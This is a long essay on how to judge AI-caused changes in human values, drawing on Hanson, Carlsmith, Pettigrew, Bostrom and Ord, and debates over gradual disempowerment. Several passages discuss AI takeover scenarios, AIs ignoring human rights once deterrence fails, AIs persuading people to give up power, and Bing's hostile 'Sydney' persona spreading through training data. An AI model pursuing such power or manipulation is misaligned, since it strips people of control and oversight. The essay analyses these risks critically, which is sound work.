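In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that people who worry about AI compare its values with their own, when they should compare them with the values their descendants would have had anyway. At the pace he expects, a decade could bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at the current rate. People alive today might then have to live with humans who are more powerful than they are and want very different things. Hanson suggests that the most feared AI scenario, in which one system rapidly improves itself and takes over, differs from this future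 mainly in that the descendants are machines, the change is even faster, and a single victor is less likely to respect the property of those it replaces.

If this is right, AI may cause only a small part of the difference between today's values and future ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he doesn't expect AI to destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would.

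Two futures can be equally far from the present and very different from each other. Suppose values would move 100 units from today's without AI, and 100 units at right angles to that with AI. The two outcomes would be about 141 units apart. So large changes without AI don't show that AI makes little difference, unless the changes with AI would be in a similar direction.

Hanson expects AIs to have fairly human values because people will design them to fill human roles in the economy. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that a system can fit into the economy without sharing human values. He also doubts that laws and social pressure would continue to protect people if AIs had most of the power. Comparing how far values would drift doesn't settle whether people would survive.

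Carlsmith finds Hanson's point about human descendants more interesting, but draws a different conclusion from it. He supposes that human values would change until people cared only about something as pointless as making paperclips. If we care about what the future is like, this would be a reason to influence it more, not to worry less about AI, since a bad outcome is still unacceptable even if it would have happened without AI.

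We are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us share their values, but Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because almost anyone would be glad not to have been given different values, including people with terrible ones. He thinks it matters more whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they fully understood the changes. Perhaps someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong. If so, a Greek who had prevented its abolition would have made a mistake by his own standards.

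Hanson can't easily rely on this, since he thinks competition, chance and economic change have shaped values much more than reasoning has. If the Greeks would still be horrified by our values after careful thought, we may have to expect that our descendants' values would horrify us too. Carlsmith suspects Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. He is also uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and he wants to leave room for changes that people would approve of on reflection.

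Hanson's argument is strongest against a critic who objects to AI merely because it will make future values unlike ours, but who would accept equally large changes without AI. That critic needs to explain why the changes AI causes are worse. If someone concludes from this that AI-driven change is harmless, Carlsmith has a strong reply. Both could be right, because values might change for the worse with or without AI. In that case, a critic should also want to address the changes that don't involve AI, and might even want to use AI to prevent some of them.

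### How could anyone estimate the no-AI baseline?

Researchers can use a control group to estimate the effect of a single conversation. But the control group in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments also talked to an AI, so it shows what would have happened without political persuasion, not without AI.

For a whole society, we could project the earlier trend. If support for a norm had grown by 3 points a year before AI, five more years at that rate would have taken it from 40 to 55 percent. But norms often spread more slowly once most of the people who are easy to persuade have accepted them. If growth had been about to slow, support might have reached only 48 percent without AI. If support is actually 50 percent, AI would then have raised it by 2 points instead of lowering it by 5. The two projections could fit the earlier data about equally well.

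Yakura and colleagues had a better method for the word "delve", because they could compare it with other words whose use had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release. They had thousands of words to choose from, and chatbots probably have little influence on most of them. It would be much harder to find values that AI doesn't affect and that used to change in the same way as the one we are studying.

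Researchers could also compare places. Suppose a company offered its chatbot in some randomly chosen towns and withheld it from others. People in the two groups of towns would still talk to one another. If the true effect on support for the norm was −5 points, and half of it spread to the towns without the chatbot, support would be 50 percent in the towns with the chatbot and 52.5 percent in the others. The researchers would find an effect of −2.5 points, half the true one. They would also completely miss the chatbot's influence on the films, news and laws that both groups share.

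Where records of people's choices exist, researchers can also train a model to predict how preferences would change with a different system, as Carroll and colleagues did for recommenders. Their model predicted well how preferences would develop under random recommendations, even though it had no data from users who had received them. It was less accurate about how well a recommender would serve people. It estimated the total of the three scores at 8.91 for the recommender that only maximised engagement, when the true total was 6.33, though it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. But this was a simulation in which the model was given the rule linking preferences to choices, and real people are more complicated.

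It is also unclear what baseline for chatbots would be equivalent to random recommendations. A chatbot that gave random answers would not resemble life without chatbots, in which people would ask a friend, use a search engine or not ask at all.

We would also have to decide what "without AI" means. It could mean a world without chatbots, or one that also lacks the earlier recommenders, translation programs and spam filters. The money and talent that went into AI would have gone elsewhere, perhaps into other technologies that change values. Carlsmith remarks that futures without AI aren't "an especially clear-cut category". The two worlds also become harder to compare over time, since small differences between them would lead to different elections, inventions and wars. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influencing people where "doing nothing" is especially hard to define.

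A range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If support for the norm would have been between 45 and 58 percent without AI, and it is now 50 percent, AI's effect is between −8 and +5 percentage points, so we can't say whether AI raised or lowered support. If support were now 65 percent, we could be fairly confident that AI had raised it, though not by how much.

Some decisions don't require an estimate of what people's values would have been without AI. A government considering a limit on what chatbots may say about moral questions has to compare a future with the limit to a future without it. In both futures, people have already used AI for years. What AI has done so far is still useful evidence about what it will do next.

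## By whose values should the change be judged?

Even an exact measurement of how AI has changed people's values would not show whether the new values are better. To judge that, we need a standard. If we use the obvious one, the values people hold now, almost any departure from them looks like a change for the worse, which undermines the reasoning behind the reversal test.

Suppose people believe they should spend six hours a week helping their neighbours, and do so. They measure the harm of spending any other amount of time as the square of the difference in hours. If AI changed both their belief and their behaviour to either five hours or seven, the harm by their present values would be 1. Someone who judges by present values will call both changes bad, and under the reversal test, they would have to explain why six hours happens to be best.

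In this case there is no coincidence to explain, because if people had started out believing in three hours, or in twelve, that number would have come out best. Bostrom and Ord's argument needs a standard that doesn't depend on the present position. People can judge intelligence by such a standard. They can look at what greater intelligence would do for health or science, and nothing guarantees that today's level is best for either.

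Failing the reversal test is therefore little reason to suspect status quo bias when a critic judges a change in values by present values. But the test doesn't settle whether the change would be bad, and the critic hasn't justified present values, because people with any other values could defend theirs in the same way. Slave owners, for example, could have rejected abolition because it looked bad by their own values.

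Judging by present values doesn't rule out every change, though. In the example, a shift of half an hour causes a harm of 0.25, while a shift of three hours causes a harm of 9. Someone who judges by present values could accept a slight shift to get better medicine and still reject a large one.

### When present values can fall short

The argument so far assumes that critics share the values that AI would change, but often they don't. Suppose a critic thinks people should spend eight hours a week helping their neighbours, while everyone else believes in six. By the critic's standard, a rise from six to seven would reduce the harm from 4 to 1, and a fall to five would increase it to 9. This critic can answer the reversal test in the ordinary way, as can vegetarians, pacifists and anyone else who thinks their society has the wrong values.

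People can also be dissatisfied with their own values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time. But he would like to care slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he expects to pick up her attitude if they spend more time together. A chatbot that had the same effect on him would improve his values by his own standard, while one that made him unable to take anything seriously would make them worse.

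Pettigrew doesn't think such preferences about one's own preferences solve the general problem of how to choose when values change. In a review that shares the book's title, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) remarks that readers may think the idea deserves more than the three pages it gets. The idea is important here because it lets people criticise their present values without first adopting someone else's.

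Others don't know how they would like their values to change, but doubt that they have them exactly right. They would judge a change by whether it brought their values closer to what is really right. The argument from coincidence applies again, since it would be remarkable if their present values matched that standard perfectly. So they have a reason to expect that some change would be an improvement, but the argument doesn't show that the change AI is causing is one.

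The theory of evolution gives one reason for such doubts. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss it because it bears on which values AI systems should follow. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, the same is true of our values. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so our holding them is no evidence that they are.

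Some of these arguments challenge only a specific value, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. If the argument against retribution succeeds, people can still judge punishment by values it doesn't challenge, such as compassion. They might conclude that it would be good to want revenge less. The reversal test then works normally, because they are judging one value by others.

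A global debunking argument targets all moral values at once. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious version, which concludes that our values are deeply mistaken and that we cannot correct them. If that were true, nobody could tell whether AI was making values better or worse, because the argument would also discredit any judgement about the change. Dale and Saad think global arguments are arguably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs.

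One response is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. The history of table manners can't show that our table manners are mistaken, because our attitudes settle what counts as good manners. The philosopher Sharon Street holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. On this view, people can still make mistakes by failing to see what follows from their attitudes. But if AI changed those attitudes enough, it would also change the moral facts, and present and later values could each be correct for the people who hold them.

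A critic can also use debunking arguments against the new values. Suppose a chatbot encourages a value because people who hold it are more likely to renew their subscriptions. That origin is no better evidence that the value is correct than an origin in natural selection would be. Someone who distrusts present values because of how people acquired them should also examine the origins of the values that AI would put in their place.

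### Judging by the values people end up with

Later people will judge the change by their own values, and they can make the opposite mistake. If AI persuades everyone that five hours a week is the right amount of time to help neighbours, they will think the old six hours was an hour too much, just as people today think five is an hour too little. Their approval is as predictable as today's disapproval, so both are weak evidence of whether the change was good.

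People whose values have changed may not notice that they have lost something. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. If stocks fell by 20 percent in each of three generations, every generation would see a moderate decline, although almost half of the fish would have disappeared. Old catch records can correct this mistake. A similar mistake about values is harder to correct, because people who read that their grandparents insisted on making some decision for themselves may not see why anyone cared.

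Philosophers of technology, including Tsjalling Swierstra, use the term "technomoral change" for the way technologies alter the moral standards by which people later judge them. The contraceptive pill, for example, made sex much less likely to lead to pregnancy, which weakened one of the main reasons for the norm against sex before marriage. People who approve of the pill today often judge it by sexual norms that it helped to create. The mechanical ventilator similarly led many countries to change their definition of death, because it could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors who switch off the machine end such a patient's life under the older definition, but the patient is already dead under the newer one.

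Neither example shows that moral standards got worse. A norm may exist to prevent a particular harm, and people can have good reason to relax it when the harm becomes easier to avoid. They can explain this to someone who still holds the old norm by pointing to the harm they both want to avoid. A change is more worrying if only the people it has already affected can see anything good about it.

Once most people are used to asking chatbots for moral advice, status quo bias will also start to favour the practice rather than count against it. If values drift as fast without AI as Hanson expects, later people will have unfamiliar values anyway, so their approval will be even weaker evidence about AI's effects.

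The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded to an argument from later approval in an online discussion. Another commenter had suggested that people could broaden their moral circle to include sophisticated AIs, in which case gradually sharing control of the future with them might not be so undesirable. Duvenaud asked whether this was just capitulation to whoever takes over. If so, he asked, could he have all of the commenter's belongings, since that might not seem so undesirable either if the commenter learned to care enough about him?

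Duvenaud agrees that a takeover would be desirable by definition to people who had changed themselves to value the welfare of whoever was in charge. But people could change themselves to be happy with anything, so coming to endorse a loss this way doesn't show that nothing was lost. He adds that those who take over are usually glad they did, and he isn't confident that AIs would include people in their moral circle.

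Duvenaud's reply is weaker against someone who thinks that some AIs already deserve moral concern, or soon will. That person offers a reason that people can assess before they change their values, as opponents of slavery did when they asked others to recognise something that was already true. His objection applies when the only argument for the new values is that people who adopt them will be content.

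Before relying on anyone's later values, we should also check that their values have changed at all. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is proud of facing death without religion but becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still has his old values and that fear is making it hard for him to act on them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, long before she expects to die. When she calls for a priest after a car accident on the way home, she is acting on her own values. The participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, whose priorities shifted only briefly, seem closer to Bill. Their statements right after talking to a chatbot are poor evidence of what they would come to value.

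### Adapted preferences

People often come to prefer what they are likely to get. The economist Amartya Sen described how people living in subjugation, such as a housewife dominated by her husband, adapt their preferences to cope. In extreme cases, they may come to prefer being dominated. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that such a preference has no authority over the person's well-being, meaning that it doesn't make domination better for them. If people who had lost all influence over their workplace came to prefer letting software run it, we could ask whether their preference also lacked authority.

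Dorsey extends the argument to a less extreme case, which Nebel discusses in detail. Erin spent years training because she wanted to be a great dancer. After much rejection she became a painter instead, and changed her preferences to avoid frustration and regret. She now prefers the life of a great painter to that of a great dancer. Dorsey denies that painting is therefore better for her. He holds that whether one life is better for someone than another can't depend on which is more likely to happen, but Erin's new preference does.

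Nebel replies that this principle excludes good reasons, such as the cost of switching to the metric system, which exists only because Americans already use other units. The principle also requires people to ignore their own point of view. Nebel asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. To lead the basketball player's life, he would need much more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy. He thinks his actual attitudes can legitimately affect the answer. People who have lived with AI for decades could make the same point about a life without it.

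Nebel accepts that some adapted preferences are poor guides. In his view, what domination is like gives Sen's housewife reasons not to want it, and her preference is irrational because it goes against those reasons. He also distinguishes the benefits of having a preference from the value of what the person prefers. In an example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a short child dreams of becoming the world's best basketball player. The child may be better off giving up the dream, but it doesn't follow that the life the child ends up with is better than the life of the world's best player. Similarly, if AI took over most interesting work, people might be happier if they stopped wanting such work, but this would not show that they were as well off without it.

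Nebel leaves open whether Erin's preference has authority. Conservatism about value, the view that existing valuable things give us reasons to keep them, implies that her identity as a painter gives her some reason to continue painting. But that reason might not be strong enough if she learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all.

A practical check, then, is to offer people the option they had given up on. Suppose someone says they would rather confide in a chatbot than in a friend, but none of their friends has had time to listen for years. If they go back to confiding in friends as soon as one is available, their preference was partly an adjustment to having no friend who could listen. If they stay with the chatbot, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have found something better or may have adapted so thoroughly that they no longer want what they lost.

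### Weighing present and later values

If neither present nor later values are a reliable standard on their own, we could give some weight to both. Suppose people would score the states before and after AI as follows.

| | By present values | By later values |
|---|---|---|
| Old state | 10 | 5 |
| New state | 4 | 9 |

Let *w* be the weight on present values, so that later values get the remaining 1 − *w*. The overall scores are

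old state: 10*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 5*w*

new state: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

The old state wins if *w* is greater than 0.4. With equal weights, it wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

Pettigrew proposes a rule of this kind for a person whose values change. He compares the present self to the chief executive of a company whose other members are the person's past and future selves. To make a decision, the present self scores each possible outcome by a weighted average of all the selves' values, and judges how likely each outcome is by its own current beliefs.

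Pettigrew scores each outcome only by the values the person would have in that outcome. The threshold of 0.4 is therefore correct only if people will adopt the later values whichever state they choose, perhaps because the change in values is already under way. If they will adopt the later values only by moving to the new state, people who keep the old state will go on scoring it 10. The new state scores at most 9, so the rule always favors the old state, whatever the weights.

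The calculation leaves out the score of 5 because nobody who keeps the old state ever comes to rate it 5. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) defends a similar principle, arguing that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do.

The same detail explains what is wrong with the thought "I'll be glad I did it". In the example, people who move to the new state will be glad, because they will score it 9 and the old one only 5. But if they had stayed, they would have scored the old state 10. Pettigrew gives the case of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows she would love a child conceived now and not wish she had waited. But she would love a child conceived later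 just as much, and since she now prefers to have a child without the illness, she should wait. Predictions that people will be grateful for AI are incomplete unless they include how people would have felt about their lives without it.

### Objections to weighting

Pettigrew's rule can favor changing your values to suit your circumstances. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She scores the conservation job 6 and expects that score to stay the same. She scores the police job only 2 because it leaves little room for self-direction, but she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity, and she would then score it 18. Under the rule, she should join the police if her future self's scores get more than a quarter of the weight.

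That may be acceptable for a career, but the same arithmetic applies to injustice. Suppose an activist could make their society less oppressive, an outcome they would score 6 at every point in their life. They could instead learn to approve of the oppression, which they would score 2 before the change and 18 after it. With equal weights for one past, one present and one future self, learning to approve averages about 7.3, compared with 6 for reducing the oppression. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind monstrous. The example also makes Duvenaud's objection more precise. If a technology made people enthusiastic enough about its own effects, their future enthusiasm could outweigh almost any present objection.

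Pettigrew responds that nothing requires the weights to be equal. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are close to one's present values, and supports this with a story by Parfit. A young Russian count, a socialist, signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an important sense the man who could release her from the promise no longer exists.

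The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that relying on closeness can favour the wrong values. Her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) starts from Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's suggestion supports giving to charity, which seems right. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows she will later prefer charity. The same suggestion supports choosing the portraits, although her later values seem morally better.

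Burri notes that Pettigrew could add that better values deserve more weight. The rule allows this, because it requires little of the weights beyond adding up to one. But someone would then have to decide which values are better before setting the weights, and for a change caused by AI, the weights were supposed to help answer that question.

Giving more weight to similar values also offers little protection against gradual change. Suppose AI shifts people's values slightly every year. Each year, people give next year's values almost as much weight as their own, because the two are similar, and accept the change. After thirty years, they may have reached a state they would have rejected at the start, because its values would have seemed too foreign to deserve much weight.

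Present and later scores may not be comparable. Suppose later people use larger numbers without caring any more strongly, so that they score the old state 10 and the new one 18 instead of 5 and 9. If their values were going to change anyway, the old state now wins only if present values get a weight above 0.57, rather than 0.4. With equal weights, the new state wins by 11 to 10, even though only the scale of the later scores has changed. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of putting different selves' values on a common scale. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty, that people can't adequately predict how a transformative experience would change what they value. The later scores in the table are predictions of this kind.

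Applying the rule to a society raises a problem that Pettigrew's own cases don't have, because many of the people who will hold the later values are not future versions of anyone alive today. A person may reasonably give less weight to a future self they have little in common with, but it is harder to justify giving other people less weight because their values differ from ours. However, what people do now will partly shape those later values, so giving them full weight would let today's decision makers create their own supporters.

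Once everyone has adopted the new values, the old ones are past values, which some philosophers think should count for nothing. Richard Brandt found it strange that anyone would decide what to do for themselves partly based on what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and always hoped she would go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but lets her grandmother's wish tip the balance. The wish seems a good reason to go, and Pettigrew thinks a person can treat a past self who made sacrifices in the same way. Later generations could likewise give some weight to the values of the people who built their schools and courts, even if, because of AI, hardly anyone still shared them.

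## Which reasons for keeping the pre-AI state meet the test?

Bostrom and Ord consider replies to the reversal test based on selection, transition costs and risk, all of which could justify keeping norms and institutions from before AI. Nebel adds that valuable things may deserve protection because they already exist. All four reasons can meet the test, but each supports keeping only part of the pre-AI state.

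### What selection can show

Bostrom and Ord accept natural selection as a reason to leave a trait alone only if the trait meets four conditions. Institutions also spread or disappear through competition, so we can ask whether they meet the same conditions.

| Condition | A trait that fails it | An institution that may fail it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the same role as when selection shaped it | A taste for sugar, which helped when food was scarce | Essays written at home to test what students know |
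| The trade-offs have not changed | Brain size, once limited by scarce food and dangerous births | Rare public consultations, from a time when officials had to read every letter |
| Selection had enough time to find the best version | A trait that is useful only when fully developed | International organisations, because there have been so few |
| Selection favoured what is good for people | A capacity for cruelty | An army that keeps a dictator in power |

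Some institutions may have met all four conditions before AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention currency and practices for resolving conflicts, which often spread because they helped the communities that used them. Societies have tried many versions of both over thousands of years.

But AI may change what an institution is for or what it costs to run. A rule that every letter to a government office gets a personal reply worked well when a letter took an hour to write. An office that receives ten thousand AI-generated letters a day can't keep that rule. Selection is therefore better evidence that an institution suited the world before AI than that it suits the world now.

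### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on selection in a more modest way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function, and explicitly make no argument about whether present institutions are ethical or just. AI could end this dependence on people even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

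People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because the buyers earn money from jobs of their own. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour and about 70 percent is consumer spending. If AI did most of the work, most people would no longer have wages to spend, companies would have less reason to make what people want, and strikes would lose much of their force.

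States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this need gave governments a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights to them. Even autocrats need some popular support. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, with AI running its offices and army, would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

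Ideas have also needed people to survive. An ideology can do great harm, but if it destroys the communities that believe in it, it eventually runs out of believers. This limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an ideology going without people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harmless early case. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

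Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive these changes. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and people have little reason to spend years learning a job that a machine is about to take over. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift from those values while people still do part of it.

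None of this implies that present values are the best possible. A state that needs soldiers has to feed them and keep them reasonably loyal, but it can still treat them badly. Dependence on people rules out some terrible institutions without selecting the best of the rest. If AI removes that dependence, we have more reason to distrust unguided changes, because one check on the worst of them will be gone.

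We can also apply the reversal test to states' dependence on their citizens. A critic who thinks it would be bad if states needed their citizens less should consider whether it would be good if states needed them more. Mass conscription might give citizens more bargaining power, but few people would want it for that reason. The critic could reply that dependence matters only because it gives people influence. In a democracy where people already have a good deal of influence, conscription might add little and would be a heavy burden, but losing most of the dependence could still be a disaster. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the critic should accept less dependence if people could keep their influence in some other way.

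### Would everyone lose influence?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that cultural evolution becomes more frightening once people no longer have to be productive, but he doubts that everyone would lose power. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned. AIs might produce most films and books, but people would still pay for them. People would also tend to imitate others whose choices visibly made them happy and successful. Davidson also finds it hard to see how a few dozen political leaders and company heads could lose control if they had truthful AIs to warn them.

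He therefore thinks the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, or that AI systems don't do what people want. He guesses that either is about ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a process in which everybody loses power to AIs that do what their developers want.

Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Shareholders could likewise keep their formal rights but lose influence. He also thinks Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely determines what people want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can already influence what billionaires believe.

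Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and later kings gave up powers partly to avoid the same fate, so the analogy may suggest a violent AI takeover rather than a gradual one. The commenter accepted that some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded by writers such as Voltaire, and that AIs might similarly persuade people to give up power. But Voltaire was much wittier than the few writers who defended the aristocracy. If AI makes good writing cheap, people who want to keep human control could produce equally engaging work even with 1 percent of the money.

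In the 2025 essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit accepts that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states. But if economies, states and culture all need people less at the same time, none may be able to correct the others when they stop serving people.

Laws could protect people for a while. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can protect a weak party by making conflict damaging for a strong one, but only while the damage is large compared with what the strong party can produce. Suppose people can cut off electricity to AI systems that ignore their rights, and the systems would lose 5 as a result. That deters the systems if they would gain 3 by ignoring those rights, but not if they would gain 50. Laws could still protect people after that, but someone would have to enforce them. If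 the enforcer is another AI, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them.

Two other criticisms concern the starting assumptions. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people now, which Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged. If institutions already serve people badly, there is less to preserve, and people may be less able to correct what goes wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped before AI could do most jobs, institutions would still need people.

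Davidson's doubts are mostly about who would lose influence. For someone who is neither a political leader nor a large shareholder, it may not matter much whether power passes to AIs or to a few hundred people. The argument gives most people a good reason to protect their influence over institutions, or to replace institutions' dependence on people with something that works as well, but no particular reason to keep the rest of their present values. Davidson would add that leaving decisions to people isn't a goal in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AIs that really served human interests might decide better.

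### Transition costs

Transition costs can be a good reason for the United States to keep its old units even though the metric system is better. For raising intelligence, Bostrom and Ord reply that a one-time transition would bring permanent benefits. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, but they often do so for trivial reasons. Games might become too easy, but people can invent new ones.

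Their reply is weaker if the benefits don't last. Suppose a country spends 20 units to redesign its exams around what current AI systems can do, and the new exams are better by 3 units a year. If they last forty years, the country gains 120 units. If new AI systems make them obsolete after five years, it gains only 15 and would have done better to keep the old exams. When technology changes quickly, it can make sense to skip some improvements and wait for one that will last. That is a reason to adapt less often, but it doesn't show that a country should never adapt.

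A loss that is temporary for a society can last for the rest of someone's life. If people stop valuing a translator's skills when she is sixty, it may not help her that younger people will train for something else. Bostrom and Ord count the total consequences, so they could accept that her loss matters and still think the gains to others outweigh it. But she would have a good reason to object, unrelated to status quo bias, and others could object on her behalf.

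Nebel's thought experiment helps separate transition costs from a preference for the status quo. A genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any transition costs. The signs will change by magic, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. A similar genie for AI could retrain every teacher overnight and rewrite every law that needs it. Critics who would still object to the change need a reason other than transition costs. Those who would accept it were objecting to the transition costs, and we can ask how large these are and who should bear them.

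Transition costs favour whichever arrangement people have already adapted to, so they can't justify going back to the state before AI. Once hospitals have reorganised their work around AI, returning to the old methods would mean hiring and training people again. Transition costs, which were a reason not to adopt AI in 2020, may therefore be a reason to keep it in 2030.

### Risk

A large possible loss can justify leaving things alone, but Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because the results could also be better than anyone expects. Their example is a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could have imagined some of the dangers, but not literature or humour.

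Bostrom and Ord add that greater intelligence could reduce other risks, for example by helping people deal with pandemics. Some of AI's effects on values may also reduce risk. If chatbots made people less willing to believe the worst about foreigners, wars might become less likely. A critic who appeals to risk has to count the dangers that a change would reduce as well as those it would create.

Steve Clarke, who defended the reversal test against Nordmann's objection, argues that attempts to improve something can backfire. Suppose it would be good if children were more patient, and a school could use AI tutors to teach patience. There is a 60 percent chance that the tutors succeed, which would be worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that they make children less patient, which would be worth −20. The expected value is

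0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

so the school should decline. It should presumably also decline to make children less patient on purpose. Rejecting both attempts doesn't commit the school to thinking that children are exactly as patient as they should be. It only needs to think that the available methods are too unreliable.

Someone who puts the chance of backfiring at 20 percent instead of 40 will calculate an expected value of +4 and accept the tutors. Clarke concludes that the reversal test can't show which side is right when the two differ only in their intuitions about risk. Status quo bias might make the critic exaggerate the danger, but the supporter might equally underestimate it because of a bias for novelty.

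Evidence can sometimes end the stalemate. The school could try the tutors in a few classes and see how often they backfire. A critic who opposes even a small trial must think the trial itself is dangerous, or that we would learn little from it about what happens when every school uses the tutors. Both can be true of technologies that change norms, because a norm may not shift until most people have adopted the technology.

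### Changes that people can't undo

A risk is more worth taking when people can reverse a bad result. Suppose a change has an even chance of being worth +10 or −10. If the change is permanent, its expected value is 0. If people can undo a bad result without loss, the possible outcomes are +10 and 0, and the expected value is +5.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of a good result, *G* the gain if the result is good, *L* the loss if it is bad, and *k* the cost of undoing a bad result, including any harm it does before people notice. The expected values are

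permanent change: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

reversible change: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*k*

where *k* is less than *L*, since otherwise nobody would bother to undo the change. In the example, if undoing the change costs 4, its expected value falls from 5 to 3.

Waiting can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose a permanent change is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and people will soon learn which. Waiting and adopting it only if it is good is worth 5 on average, minus whatever they lose through the delay, while adopting it now is worth 0 on average. Someone can therefore refuse to make any permanent change yet, in either direction, because they want to keep the chance to correct a mistake, even if they don't think the present state is the best one.

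Some value changes are hard to undo because people who have adopted the new values may no longer want the old ones back. Others become hard to undo when people lose the skills or influence they would need to reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that harmful regimes of the past still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. These corrections were often slow and terrible, so *k* was high. If institutions stop relying on people, a similar failure could last indefinitely, which is why they describe the loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible".

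Davidson is more optimistic about correcting mistakes. He expects gradual disempowerment to become easier to understand as it happens, and thinks people could then use powerful AI to respond. He also thinks people would have an enormous incentive to act if everyone were losing power. A sudden takeover would leave no time to respond, so he considers preparing for one more urgent.

Kulveit and colleagues think it would be hard to act in time, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Davidson partly agrees when he develops the strongest version of their argument, in which people prefer AIs that play down the danger and come to believe that nothing important is being lost. He doesn't find this scenario very likely, but it shows how people could have the time and incentive to respond and still not do so.

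Refusing to change can also cause permanent losses. If a country waits ten years before letting AI review criminal convictions, innocent people may spend those years in prison. Still, the country can usually allow a technology later, but it may be much harder to withdraw one that courts and companies rely on.

Irreversibility is a good reason to adopt AI in ways that people can later undo. A hospital could keep enough doctors who can make a diagnosis without AI, and a city could let software award benefits under a licence that expires unless the council renews it. Neither measure requires going back to how things were before AI, but both will be of little use if people's values change so much that nobody wants to go back.

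### Keeping things that are already valuable

Even if AI could replace a practice with a better one at no cost or risk, many people would still feel that something was lost. *Rescuing conservatism* (G. A. Cohen, 2011) defends conservatism about value, a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved the statue from a unique material and later realised that he could destroy it and use the material to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should leave the *David* alone even though the *Eve* would be better, because destroying the *David* for a little more beauty would mean treating it as a mere container of beauty, when people should also value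 this particular statue.

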